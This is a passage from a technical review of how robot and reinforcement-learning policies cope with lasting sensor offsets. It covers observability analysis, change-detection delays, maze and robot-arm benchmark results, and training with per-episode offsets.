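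That apparent protection disappeared when the policies controlled the arm themselves. Malili gave them a constant 10 mm offset and measured how far it moved the point where the gripper closed. In all 15 policies that met the conditions for the test, the shift was larger than $\alpha$ predicted. In 8 of them, it was at least 80% of the shift in a policy trained without noise. The arm's position indicates where the can is only while someone who sees the can is steering. Once the policy steers, the arm moves according to the false reading, so its position seems to confirm that reading.

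The other seven policies followed the offset only partly. Three of these were simple networks trained with the strongest noise. When Malili moved the real can, they followed it only 60% to 81% of the way, so their smaller response to the offset was no real protection. The other four were of a different type, on which nobody has run this check, and they may have had some protection.

The caution lowered success rates even with perfect readings. On the can task, policies of the second type succeeded every time if trained without noise, but in 88%, 65% and 22% of attempts after training with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise. Noise training didn't help them against fast noise either, possibly because they carry out eight actions per reading and so average over time anyway. Averaging doesn't remove an offset, because it is the same in every reading. Until the gripper touches the can, a policy whose sensor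 is off by 10 mm receives exactly the same inputs as if the sensor were correct and the can stood 10 mm further along.

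## When an agent can tell an offset from a change of state

A single sensor reading $o = s + b$ fits infinitely many pairs of true position $s$ and offset $b$. A cart whose sensor reads 5 cm may be at 5 cm with a correct sensor, at 4 cm with an offset of 1 cm, or at −20 cm with an offset of 25 cm. To tell these cases apart, an agent needs other evidence of the true position, such as a gripper's first contact with a can, which shows where the can is.

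An offset is identifiable if the agent can in principle work it out from its readings and actions. Whether it can depends on the machine, its sensors and its surroundings. If the readings and actions don't contain enough information, a better learning algorithm won't help.

### What ends the ambiguity

If a second sensor measures the same position correctly, the difference between the two readings is the offset. *VILENS* (2021), a method for tracking the motion of walking robots, applies this idea to velocity. The robot can calculate its velocity from its leg movements, but the result is biased if its feet slip. Its camera and inertial sensors provide a separate estimate, and comparing the two reveals the bias. If both sensors have unknown offsets, the agent learns only the difference between the offsets.

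A landmark is like a second sensor that works in one place. If the cart rolls over a switch at 20 cm while its sensor reads 23 cm, the offset is 3 cm. *The Kinetics Observer* (2024), another estimator for legged robots, cannot determine a robot's position or heading from its body sensors alone, but it could if it were given the locations where the feet touch the ground.

The third possibility is physics that depends on absolute position. Suppose a spring pulls the cart towards zero, so that without a command it keeps 90% of its distance at each step. The cart is standing at zero when either somebody pushes it to 5 cm or its sensor shifts by 5 cm. The next four readings are:

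| Event | Cart without a spring | Cart with a spring |
|---|---|---|
| Push of 5 cm | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 |
| Sensor shift of 5 cm | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Gravity gives a walking robot some of the information that the spring provides. Because it always pulls in the same direction, it reveals how far the body is tilted. In *Invariant Filtering for Legged Humanoid Locomotion on Dynamic Rigid Surfaces* (2022), it also reveals the heading of a humanoid on a moving surface if the surface slopes, but not if it is horizontal.

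### Four possible places in a maze

Walls are another part of the physics that depends on absolute position. Ada and colleagues describe an agent in a maze whose position readings have an unknown offset. While the offset stays constant,

$$o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

so the agent knows how far it has moved but not where it is. It goes north for three steps and then bumps into a wall, so it must have started three steps south of one. In their maze, this leaves four candidate regions. (They train a diffusion model to propose such candidates.)

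Each candidate position implies an offset. If the agent's northward reading is 7 and one of the possible walls is at 4, that candidate requires an offset of 3. If the agent then moves two steps east without a collision, it can discard every candidate with a wall in the way. But if two parts of the maze have identical layouts, it may never find out which one it is in.

The cart can do the same at the end of its track. If it gets a command to move forward and its reading stays at 53 cm, it has probably reached the end, which is at 50 cm. That would make the offset 3 cm.

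In both examples, the agent has to move to learn anything. *Observer design for position and velocity bias estimation* (2015) calls a system *strongly observable* if every sequence of inputs distinguishes any two starting states, and *weakly observable* if, for any two starting states, at least one sequence does. The maze is at best weakly observable, because an agent that stands still learns nothing. In the paper's example, a camera measures only the direction to a moving object. If the object moves straight away from the camera, the direction stays the same whatever the distance.

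### The observability test

Control engineers have a standard test for whether readings determine a state. To apply it to an offset, one includes the offset in the state. For the cart, the state becomes $x = (s, b)$. If the cart keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its position at each step and then moves by the action $a$,

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + \begin{bmatrix} a_t \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad o_t = H x_t, \qquad F = \begin{bmatrix} \lambda & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

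The first reading is $Hx$. The second is $HFx$ plus the action, which the agent knows. Stacking the two rows gives the observability matrix

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} H \\ HF \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ \lambda & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows you can choose so that none is a combination of the others. Solving uniquely for $n$ unknowns requires a rank of $n$, so two unknowns require a rank of 2.

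| Cart | Rows of the matrix | Rank | What the agent can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spring, $\lambda = 1$ | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1 of 2 | Only the sum $s + b$ |
| Spring, $\lambda = 0.9$ | (1, 1), (0.9, 1) | 2 of 2 | Position and offset |
| No spring, second sensor correct | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2 of 2 | Position and offset |
| No spring, second sensor with its own offset | (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) | 2 of 3 | The difference between the offsets |

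Without a spring, each command is simply added to the cart's position. The second reading is always $o_1 + a$, whatever the offset, so it contains no new information. This is why the agent that kept a list of possible positions could not shorten it when the offset was constant.

With the spring, the readings are $o_1 = s + b$ and $o_2 = 0.9s + a + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes the offset and leaves

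$$s = 10\,(o_1 + a - o_2)$$

If a cart is at 10 cm, the offset is 1 cm and there is no command, the readings are 11 and 10 cm. The formula gives a position of 10 cm, and subtracting that from the 11 cm reading gives the 1 cm offset.

### From an identifiable offset to an accurate estimate

Full rank means that a solution exists, but the solution may be very sensitive to noise. In the formula above, the factor of 10 also multiplies the errors in the two readings. If those errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the position error has standard deviation $10\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 14 times the sensor noise. With a weaker spring that leaves 99% of the distance at each step, the rank is still 2, but the error is about 141 times the noise.

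More readings make the estimate of the offset much more accurate. With the stronger spring, a least-squares fit to ten readings has an error of about 1.1 times the noise, and 100 readings reduce this to 0.11 times. These figures assume that the agent knows the physics exactly, and more readings don't remove the error caused by a mistake in the physics. If the spring actually leaves 91% of the distance but the agent believes it leaves 90%, a correct sensor reads 10 cm and then 9.1 cm, and the agent concludes that it started at 9 cm and that the sensor has an offset of 1 cm.

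In practice, an estimator updates its answer with every reading, and Friedland (1969), in *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering*, showed how to do this for a constant bias in a linear system. The best estimate of the state is

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} + V_x \hat{b}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the estimate calculated as if there were no bias, $\hat{b}$ is the estimated bias, and $V_x$ is a matrix that converts the bias into a correction. A designer can therefore keep an existing estimator and add a second one that estimates the bias from the first one's residuals, the differences between the readings it predicts and the actual readings.

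In the cart example, the residuals reveal the offset only when the spring is attached. Suppose the cart's true position is 10 cm and the sensor's offset is 1 cm. An estimator that takes the sensor reading as the true position starts from 11 cm. With the spring, it predicts a next reading of 9.9 cm. The cart actually moves to 9 cm, so the sensor reads 10 cm and the residual is 0.1 cm, a tenth of the offset. Without the spring, the estimator predicts 11 cm and the sensor reads 11 cm, so the residual is zero however large the offset is.

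### What walking robots cannot observe

Bloesch, Hutter and colleagues apply the observability test to legged robots in *State Estimation for Legged Robots*. They use joint angles and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines accelerometers and gyroscopes. The state they estimate includes the robot's position, velocity and orientation, the points where its feet touch the ground, and the IMU's offsets.

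The robot's absolute position and its yaw, or heading, are provably always unobservable. Moving the robot and all its footholds by a metre, or turning them together around a vertical axis, would leave every sensor reading the same. The robot can almost always work out everything else, including the IMU's offsets, as long as at least one foot is on the ground.

The exceptions matter because robots are often close to them. The offsets are identifiable if the body is turning about a non-horizontal axis and at least three feet, not all in a line, are on the ground. If the body stops turning, the rank drops by 2, and in the worst case that Bloesch and colleagues list, it drops by 5. Their software therefore lets the operator switch off offset estimation during critical tasks. They also note that special manoeuvres can make the offsets identifiable.

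Additional sensors can remove this weakness. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) adds an IMU to each foot, so the matrix keeps its rank even when the robot stands still. For a four-legged robot, the rank is 72 with 75 unknowns, which leaves only the three coordinates of the robot's absolute position undetermined.

Yaw is also unobservable, but this version of the test replaces the robot's equations with linear approximations around the estimated state, which makes yaw look observable. *Contact-Aided Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2018) uses equations in which how the error changes doesn't depend on the estimate, so the test correctly shows that both position and yaw are unobservable.

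Zhao, Duncan and Howey (2015), in *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries*, also found that a battery's exact and linearised models have different observability conditions. They then estimated the battery's charge together with sensor biases of the kind that ageing or poor calibration causes.

According to *Proprioceptive Invariant State Estimation for Humanoid Robots on Non-Inertial Ground* (2026), a humanoid's standard sensors also do not determine the orientation of its body or of the foot it stands on when the ground is moving. Three IMUs on the torso, not all in a line, would make the body's orientation observable again.

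These results mean that whether sensor offsets can be corrected depends on which quantities the policy uses. If a walking policy needs only tilt and velocity, the robot's own readings are enough to correct the offsets. A policy that must keep the robot at a particular spot on a stage also needs a landmark or another source of information about the robot's absolute position.

### Offsets that keep changing

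So far, we have assumed that the offset is constant. *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Inertial Navigation* (Hernandez, Tsotsos and Soatto, 2013) shows that the state of a device navigating with a camera and an IMU is observable, apart from the choice of a reference frame, only if the IMU's biases are exactly constant. Engineers had generally considered such devices observable, but if the biases can change slowly in an arbitrary way, many different paths fit the same readings.

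The possible paths still lie within limits that widen if the biases can change faster and narrow if the device's rotation and acceleration vary more. Similarly, if the offset of the cart with a spring can change by up to 0.1 cm between two readings, the position formula can be wrong by up to 1 cm, even without noise.

A steady ramp is more predictable than an arbitrary change, so an agent can treat its rate as a third unknown. With the spring, the rows of the matrix are (1, 1, 0), (0.9, 1, 1) and (0.81, 1, 2), which have rank 3. The agent can therefore find its position, the offset and the rate from three readings, but the error in its position estimate is about 245 times the sensor noise. Without the spring, the rank is 2 and the agent can find the rate but not the offset.

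When an offset is not identifiable, an estimator can still allow for it. In *Recursive Filtering in the Presence of Biases with Irreducible Uncertainty* (1976), Friedland simplified his earlier method for cases in which filtering cannot reduce the uncertainty about the bias.

### Why a memoryless policy cannot use this information

All these methods compare readings from different times or different sensors. A memoryless policy with one position sensor can't make either comparison. On the cart with a spring, the right action is −4.5 cm when the position is 5 cm and the sensor is correct, and −3.6 cm when the position is 4 cm and the sensor has an offset of 1 cm. The reading is 5 cm in both cases, so the policy must respond to both in the same way. Training can find the best compromise between the two actions, but it cannot make the policy choose the right one each time. Choosing actions at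 random doesn't help, because the policy would use the same probabilities in both cases.

A policy that receives the last two readings and the last action has all the inputs to the formula for the position, but it may not learn to use them. If every sensor in the training data was correct, the latest reading was always enough, so comparing it with earlier ones would not have improved the policy's performance in training. Without the spring, even a complete history is consistent with every possible offset until the cart hits something.

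A memoryless policy with several sensors is a partial exception, because a single observation can contain readings that disagree. *From Festival Video to the Stage* describes a dancing humanoid with a memoryless policy trained on drifting position estimates. The policy learned to rely less on those estimates rather than infer their offset. A robot cannot find its absolute position from its joints and IMU, so the policy could hardly have done better with the sensors it had.

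### How long it takes to notice a shift

An agent can detect a recent sensor shift more easily than an offset that has been there from the start. Even the cart without a spring can detect the shift if it knows its starting position and moves exactly as commanded. It subtracts its expected position from each reading. The difference $d_t$ averages zero while the sensor is correct, and $m$ after the sensor has shifted by $m$.

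The standard method for spotting such a change is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, it keeps a running sum

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \frac{m}{\sigma^2}\left(d_t - \frac{m}{2}\right)\right)$$

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. Differences above $m/2$ increase the sum and smaller ones reduce it, but never below zero. The test can find shifts that are invisible in a plot of the data. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, it detected one after 60 samples.

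A lower threshold gives quicker detection but more false alarms. If $A$ is the average number of steps between false alarms, the average delay is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 \ln A}{m^2}$$

The formula divides $\ln A$, the evidence needed to raise an alarm, by $m^2/2\sigma^2$, the average evidence each reading adds after the shift. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) confirms this relationship in simulations with a different test.

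The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays numerically. For $\sigma = 1$ and $A = 1{,}000$, the two sets of results are:

| Shift $m$ | Delay from the formula | Calculated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
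| 0.5 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 | 243 |
| 0.01 | 138,000 | 819 |

The formula's delay of 1,380 steps cannot be right, because the test raises a false alarm every 1,000 steps on average when nothing has changed. For a shift of 0.01, the calculated delay is hardly shorter than the time between false alarms, so an alarm gives almost no information about the sensor. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the calculated delay from 31 to 49 steps for a shift of 0.5, and from 243 to 605 steps for a shift of 0.1.

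These tests are designed for a sudden shift of known size. If the shift grows, early readings contain almost no evidence and later ones contain much more. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is the time it takes for the total evidence to reach $\ln A$. For an offset that grows by $r$ per step, the total after $n$ steps is about $r^2 n^3 / 6\sigma^2$, so

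$$\text{delay} \approx \left(\frac{6\sigma^2 \ln A}{r^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $A = 1{,}000$, a ramp of 0.01 per step takes about 75 steps to detect, and the offset has reached 0.75 by then. A ramp of 0.001 takes about 350 steps, and the offset has reached 0.35. Drift at a tenth of the speed therefore takes 4.6 times as long to detect, but the offset is smaller at detection. The test is also more complicated, because it has to reprocess a window of recent readings at every step instead of updating a single sum. If the rate of growth is unknown, it must also try different rates.

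For very slow drift, errors in the expected position matter more than sensor noise. Suppose the cart's sensor drifts by 1 mm per hour, its noise is 1 cm, and it takes ten readings per second. If one false alarm per million steps is acceptable, the formula gives a delay of about 22,000 steps, or 37 minutes, by which time the offset is only 0.6 mm. But if every move of the cart has a random error of 0.1 mm, its expected position will typically be wrong by 1.5 cm by then, so the test could not distinguish the sensor's drift from the cart's slipping.

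A sensor that always drifts a little also has no fixed normal state to compare with. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) therefore treats data as normal if their average is at most $m$, and raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the average is higher. For a robustly trained policy, an engineer could set $m$ to the radius used in training, or slightly lower, because offsets just above $m$ take a long time to detect.

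## Tests of robustly trained policies under changed observations

A policy that cannot work out its sensor's offset has to rely on whatever tolerance for false readings it gained in training. In 2025, Ada and colleagues measured this tolerance in simulated mazes, in the most direct test so far of a robustly trained policy under lasting offsets. The robust policy scored about five times as high as ordinary policies in the smaller maze, but did as badly as they did in the larger one.

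### Offsets from electricity meters and exchange rates

All the policies were trained on standard offline datasets, which contain no sensor errors. In the tests, Ada and colleagues added an offset to the first two values of every observation, which in the Maze2D tasks are the ball's coordinates. The offset stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes. The policy isn't told the offset, and it can't infer it from the first reading because each episode starts at a random place in the maze.

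The offsets follow real records, so their changes don't fit a simple formula. The five sources are half-hourly electricity demand in Australian states, daily exchange rates, and three collections of individual customers' electricity use. Those three collections derive from the same original data, so the sources are less varied than they seem.

Each entry in a record supplies the offset for one episode. The researchers subtract the record's average from the entry, divide by the record's range, and scale the result to the range of positions in the training data. In a maze whose coordinate runs from 0 to 10, an entry that lies 30% of the range above the average becomes an offset of about 3. A ball at 2 then appears to be at 5, and a ball at 9 appears to be at 12, outside the maze.

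The robust method in this test is RORL, which trains a policy to change its actions only slightly in response to small errors around each recorded state. The researchers compared it with Diffusion-QL, TD3+BC and IQL, three offline methods without such protection.

### One maze where robust training made no difference, and one where it might have

The table gives normalised scores, averaged over several episodes and five repetitions of the experiment.

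| Source of the offsets | Medium maze: RORL | Diffusion-QL | TD3+BC | Large maze: RORL | Diffusion-QL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian demand | 80.7 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Customers, first set | 37.8 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Customers, second set | 33.7 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Customers, third set | 37.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −1.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
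| Exchange rates | 60.9 | 3.5 | −3.7 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Average | 50.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

IQL averaged 9.6 in the medium maze and 2.9 in the large one. A random policy scores 0, so no policy did much better than chance in the large maze.

Ada and colleagues conclude that robust policies "fail to cope with evolving observation functions". The results from the large maze support this, but those from the medium maze support it less well, because RORL's lowest score there, 33.7, is higher than Diffusion-QL's best. For two of the five sources, RORL alone did at least as well as RORL combined with the researchers' correction method.

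Whether an average of 50 counts as a failure depends on what RORL scores with correct readings. Ada and colleagues do not give that figure. Yang and colleagues, who introduced RORL, tested it on running robots, a robot hand and AntMaze, but not on the ball mazes. The best substitute is RORL's highest score with the correction method, which was 136 in the medium maze and 139 in the large one. A policy should rarely do better with imperfectly corrected readings than with correct ones, so RORL's score with correct readings is probably at least that high.

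By this measure, RORL lost about 63% of its score in the medium maze and 98% in the large one when the offsets were added, while Diffusion-QL lost about 90% in the medium maze. These results support the researchers' conclusion if "fail" means losing most of the return. If "fail" means that robust training brings no benefit, the medium-maze result is evidence against the conclusion, because RORL lost a smaller share of its score there than Diffusion-QL did.

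It is weak evidence, though, because RORL differs from the other methods in more than its robustness. It trained for 3 million steps, compared with 1 million for Diffusion-QL and TD3+BC. It also uses ten critics and lowers its estimates for unfamiliar situations, which helps even when the sensors are correct. In tests by Yang and colleagues on 15 datasets from running robots, without sensor errors, RORL averaged 85.7, compared with 50.8 for SAC-10, the method they built it on.

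A fairer comparison would therefore run SAC-10 in the mazes with the same offsets. Breaking down the scores by offset size would also help. All the policies scored best with the Australian records, where some episodes probably had offsets close to zero because electricity demand regularly passes through its average. RORL may have earned much of its 50 points in episodes where the sensor was nearly right.

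The ordinary policies also failed in most of the other tasks. In AntMaze, Diffusion-QL averaged between 6.0 and 18.9, depending on the layout. In a kitchen task, where the offsets affected two joint angles of a robot arm, it averaged 13.8. Ada and colleagues also tested a newer method, flow Q-learning, on a task in which an arm has to move a cube. It averaged 0.1 with offsets that were a quarter of the usual scale but affected 17 sensor values at once, including every joint position and velocity.

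### Offsets a hundred times larger than the training radius

RORL's training did not cover offsets this large. For the mazes, Ada and colleagues trained it with a radius of 0.03 for the policy and 0.01 for the critics. They did not rescale the readings, so these radii are in the maze's units of length.

In one large-maze task, the offsets ranged from 2.26 to 11.30 units and averaged 5.51. These figures are listed as Diffusion-QL's errors in locating the ball, which equal the offsets because the policy takes its readings at face value. An offset of 5.51 units shifts at least one of the ball's two coordinates by about 3.9 units or more. That is at least 130 times the larger radius used in training, and even for the smallest offset the ratio is over 50.

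Earlier tests of RORL were much milder. The strongest attacks that Yang and colleagues used had a radius 4 to 30 times the policy's training radius, depending on the robot.

In another experiment, Ada and colleagues reduced the offsets to 75%, 50% and 25% of their full size in two ball mazes and three AntMaze layouts. Diffusion-QL's score dropped suddenly even at 25%. They did not include RORL in this experiment. At 25%, the average offset in the large-maze task is still about 30 times the radius of RORL's perturbation set. It would fit inside the set only if it were reduced to less than 1% of its full size.

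These results do not contradict the worst-case guarantee, which never applied to such offsets. But they suggest that radii like RORL's are too small to be useful for a miscalibrated position sensor. With the correction method, the policy in the large-maze task scored well above chance even though its estimate of the ball's position was off by 0.87 units on average. An error of 0.03 units would hardly have affected any of the policies, robust or not.

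A much larger radius would not have solved the problem. With a radius of 5.5 units, the same reading could come from many parts of the maze where the ball has to move in different directions.

### Size, persistence and the order of the offsets

The offsets in this benchmark are both large and persistent, so the scores cannot separate the effect of their size from that of their persistence. RORL might have done just as badly with noise of 5.5 units drawn afresh at every step, but the benchmark does not test this.

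One experiment did vary how long each offset lasted. Instead of keeping it constant for the whole episode, Ada and colleagues changed it every 50 steps. They did not run RORL in this experiment either, but Diffusion-QL's average scores were:

| Task | Same offset for the whole episode | New offset every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, medium maze | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| AntMaze, smallest layout | 16.1 | 38.7 |
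| AntMaze, medium layout | 18.9 | 17.2 |
| AntMaze, large layout | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The offsets that lasted only 50 steps did less harm in one layout and about the same in the other three. This suggests that an offset's size mattered at least as much as its persistence. But an error that pushes in the same direction for 50 steps can still send a ball or robot a long way down the wrong corridor.

The word "evolving" in the researchers' conclusion also needs some care, because the four policies in the maze comparison carry nothing over from one episode to the next. Shuffling the episodes into random order would not change their expected average scores. For these policies, the benchmark measures how well they cope with an unknown calibration offset in a sensor. How that offset changes over the weeks matters only to a method that tries to predict it.

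Because these policies are also memoryless, they could have learned at most a compromise between the possible offsets. No policy in the benchmark was trained with offsets, so the results don't show how good such a compromise could be, or whether a policy with memory could learn to do better.

Preliminary results were similar when Ada and colleagues added a scale error to the offsets in the large maze. Diffusion-QL averaged 1.8, compared with 3.5 for the offsets alone.

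A cleaner test would expose one robustly trained policy to constant offsets and to noise redrawn at each step, using the same sizes for both, from inside the policy's robustness radius to well beyond it. The drone experiment by Joshi and colleagues came close, but it used policies trained with random noise rather than against an adversary.

### A denoiser that left the offset in place

Yang and Xu's denoiser, DMBP, is designed to repair observations before the policy receives them. Ada and colleagues report scores only for DMBP combined with a forecaster, which predicts each episode's offset from those of past episodes and subtracts the prediction. They write that DMBP did poorly without the forecaster because it relies on a correct starting state.

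The combined version is still informative because the forecaster subtracts the same amount from every reading in an episode. If its prediction is wrong, the readings still have a constant offset, smaller than the original, which DMBP then has to handle.

Adding DMBP to the forecaster barely reduced the error. In the large-maze task, the average error fell by 4%, from 1.76 to 1.69 units, and the largest error stayed at 6.28 units. Across the two mazes, the four policies' average scores changed by between −3.2 and +5.0 points, and half of the changes were negative.

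One would expect this from a model that has learned to remove errors that are independent from one step to the next. It compares each reading with its own earlier estimates, and if the reading and the estimates are all wrong by the same amount, they agree with each other. The size of the offset may also have contributed. For this maze, the researchers got the best results by setting DMBP for noise of 0.25, and the typical remaining offset was about seven times that. A poor choice of setting is unlikely to explain the result, because they tried several noise settings for each task and reported the best one.

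### Small changes to a camera are large changes to an image

Many policies act on images, where drift rarely adds a fixed amount to each pixel value. It may come from an aging lamp, a bumped camera, or dust on the lens. These changes can look minor to a person but lie far outside the perturbation sets used in training.

Robust training for video games typically allows each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, and an attack at this full radius is practically invisible. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the radius is 1. If the lighting becomes 10% stronger, a pixel with a brightness of 200 changes to 220, which is 20 times the radius. Suppose instead that a dark object with a brightness of 50 stands in front of a background with a brightness of 200. If the camera turns just enough to move the picture by one pixel, pixels along one edge of the object jump from 50 to 200,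 which is 150 times the radius.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared these two kinds of change for policies that play games. According to a later paper by Korkmaz, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the comparison covered how similar the changed images look to the originals and how much each change harms the policy. It found that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise. Training against worst-case pixel changes made policies worse at handling some other changes, rather than just failing to help.

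*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a result that may help explain why robustly trained policies can fail when their observations drift. Policies react especially strongly to certain patterns of pixel change, and these patterns are similar for adversarially trained and ordinary policies. If adversarial training mainly limits how a policy reacts to tiny changes, the policy can still depend on those patterns, and a change of lighting or viewpoint can contain them at many times the strength of those tiny changes.

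### Robot arms with a moved camera

Korkmaz's comparison included robustly trained policies. The larger and more recent tests with moved cameras use policies without robust training, so they can show how much moving the camera harms performance but not whether robust training helps.

Most of these tests use *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards.

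According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 task variants, each of which changes one of seven things: the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of objects. The camera's position, angle or field of view changes in 1,599 variants. The 1,601 variants in the "sensor noise" category distort or degrade the image. Under the official rules, a policy may train only on the original demonstrations and gets one attempt at each variant.

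The success rates below come from the benchmark itself and from two 2026 papers. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces the w²VLA model, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* introduces MCF-Proto.

| Model | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 8.1% | 15.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 88.7% | 75.8% |
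| OpenVLA-OFT_w | 10.4% | 76.8% | 49.9% |
| w²VLA | 9.8% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7% | 98.3% | 84.0% |

All five models did worse with a moved camera than with sensor noise, by between 14 and 78 points. The gap was largest for w²VLA. Noise lowered its success rate by only half a point, and its score under noise was the highest of the 14 models in that paper's comparison, but moving the camera cut its success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

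The effect of moving the camera also depends on the task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.3% of the camera variants in a group of tasks with varying object positions, but in only 38.7% in a group of long tasks. Under sensor noise, its success rates in the same two groups were 96.3% and 63.5%.

Four of the five models coped fairly well with changed lighting, even though it can last for a whole episode, just as a new camera position can. Persistence alone therefore does not explain the failures. The more important difference between the two changes is that stronger light leaves every object in the same place in the picture, so the right movement for a bowl on the left is still to the left.

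When the camera moves, the same place in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table. Suppose a policy still relies on the old camera angle after the camera has turned by 10° around the arm's base. If it reaches for an object 30 cm from the base, it will miss by about 5 cm, in the same direction every time. Unlike an additive offset, this error grows with the object's distance from the base.

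*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* offers a similar explanation. Most such models describe movements in fixed room coordinates, so a new viewpoint changes which movement is correct for a given observation. The paper's model, MCF-Proto, describes movements relative to a frame of reference based on the current observation. Its gains over earlier models were largest when cameras were moved or starting poses changed.

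*ΔWAM* (2026) is the closest of these models to the idea behind smoothness penalties, because its training gives more weight to errors that affect the robot's actions. This helped with noisy observations, and the model had the best overall success rate in its comparison, 87.8%. But with a moved camera, it succeeded in 60.9% of the variants, 14.9 points below the best competitor. The paper concludes that such weighting alone does not solve the problem of new viewpoints.

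A moved camera should in one respect be easier to deal with than the cart's offset, because the image often contains the information needed to correct for the new viewpoint. It shows the table, the arm's base and the background in unfamiliar positions, whereas a single reading of 5 cm contains no sign that the sensor is wrong. The policies did not use this information because nothing in their training had required it.

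### When noise does more harm

*LIBERO-Plus* has no common scale for camera movements and image noise. Its moved cameras may simply have been the more severe change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) makes such comparisons a little easier by testing each change at three levels of severity. Its success rates for GR00T-N1.7, another vision-language-action model, include the following:

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
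|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 63.0% | 46.0% | 29.0% |
| Camera shaking | 66.0% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Brightness | 62.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
| Noise in the joint readings | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Noise in the measured pose of the gripper | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |

Some of these results fit the pattern that lasting errors do more harm than changing ones. At medium severity, shifting the camera reduced the model's performance far more than shaking it, and noise in the joint readings made little difference at any severity. But severe shaking did almost as much harm as a severe shift, and noise in the measured gripper pose did the most harm.

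This does not contradict the result for the cart, where the noise and the offset were the same size. *LIBERO-MOR* does not match its levels that way, so a "severe" error in one sensor may be much larger than in another. The two noise tests also show that the effect of an error depends heavily on what the policy uses the sensor for. The model seems to need precise information about its gripper's position but hardly any about its joints. A lasting error in the joint readings might therefore also have done little damage, just as an offset would not disturb a walking robot that has learned to ignore the faulty sensor.

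## Training policies on lasting sensor errors

None of the policies in the maze tests had trained on lasting offsets. Robust training may fail only because it uses the wrong errors, in which case training on lasting ones would solve the problem. Designers can easily try this in a simulator, where they can add any error to the readings.

### Drawing an offset once per episode

The usual method adds two errors to every reading. Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023), in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, use it for a robot that pushes a box across a table:

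$$o_t = s_t + \delta^{\text{episode}} + \delta_t^{\text{step}}$$

The simulator draws $\delta^{\text{episode}}$ at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end, but draws $\delta_t^{\text{step}}$ afresh at every step. Over thousands of episodes, the policy experiences thousands of different offsets. For sensors that drift within an episode, the offset can wander instead, with a small random change at each step:

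$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta_t$$

In an early example, OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a given orientation with a five-fingered robot hand, and then ran it on a physical hand (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). The simulation included slightly misplaced motion-capture markers, a sensor error that lasts.

When cameras located the block, the policy trained with sensor noise achieved a median of 11.5 consecutive rotations on the physical hand, compared with 3.5 for a policy trained without it. With a much more precise motion-capture system, the medians were 13 and 8.5. Each median comes from only ten trials, and the researchers removed both kinds of noise together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the lasting offsets contributed. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later robot-hand project, also used both kinds and set their sizes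 with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of training conditions as the policy improves.

Walking robots have a similar problem with elevation maps, which are grids of ground heights around the robot. The robot builds its map from measurements taken at different moments, which it lines up using an estimate of its own movement. If that estimate drifts, parts of the map end up in the wrong place. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) therefore adds a random shift to the map for each training terrain. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) also adds random drift to its maps. In *Watch Your Step*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026) shift the map by a constant amount in each episode.

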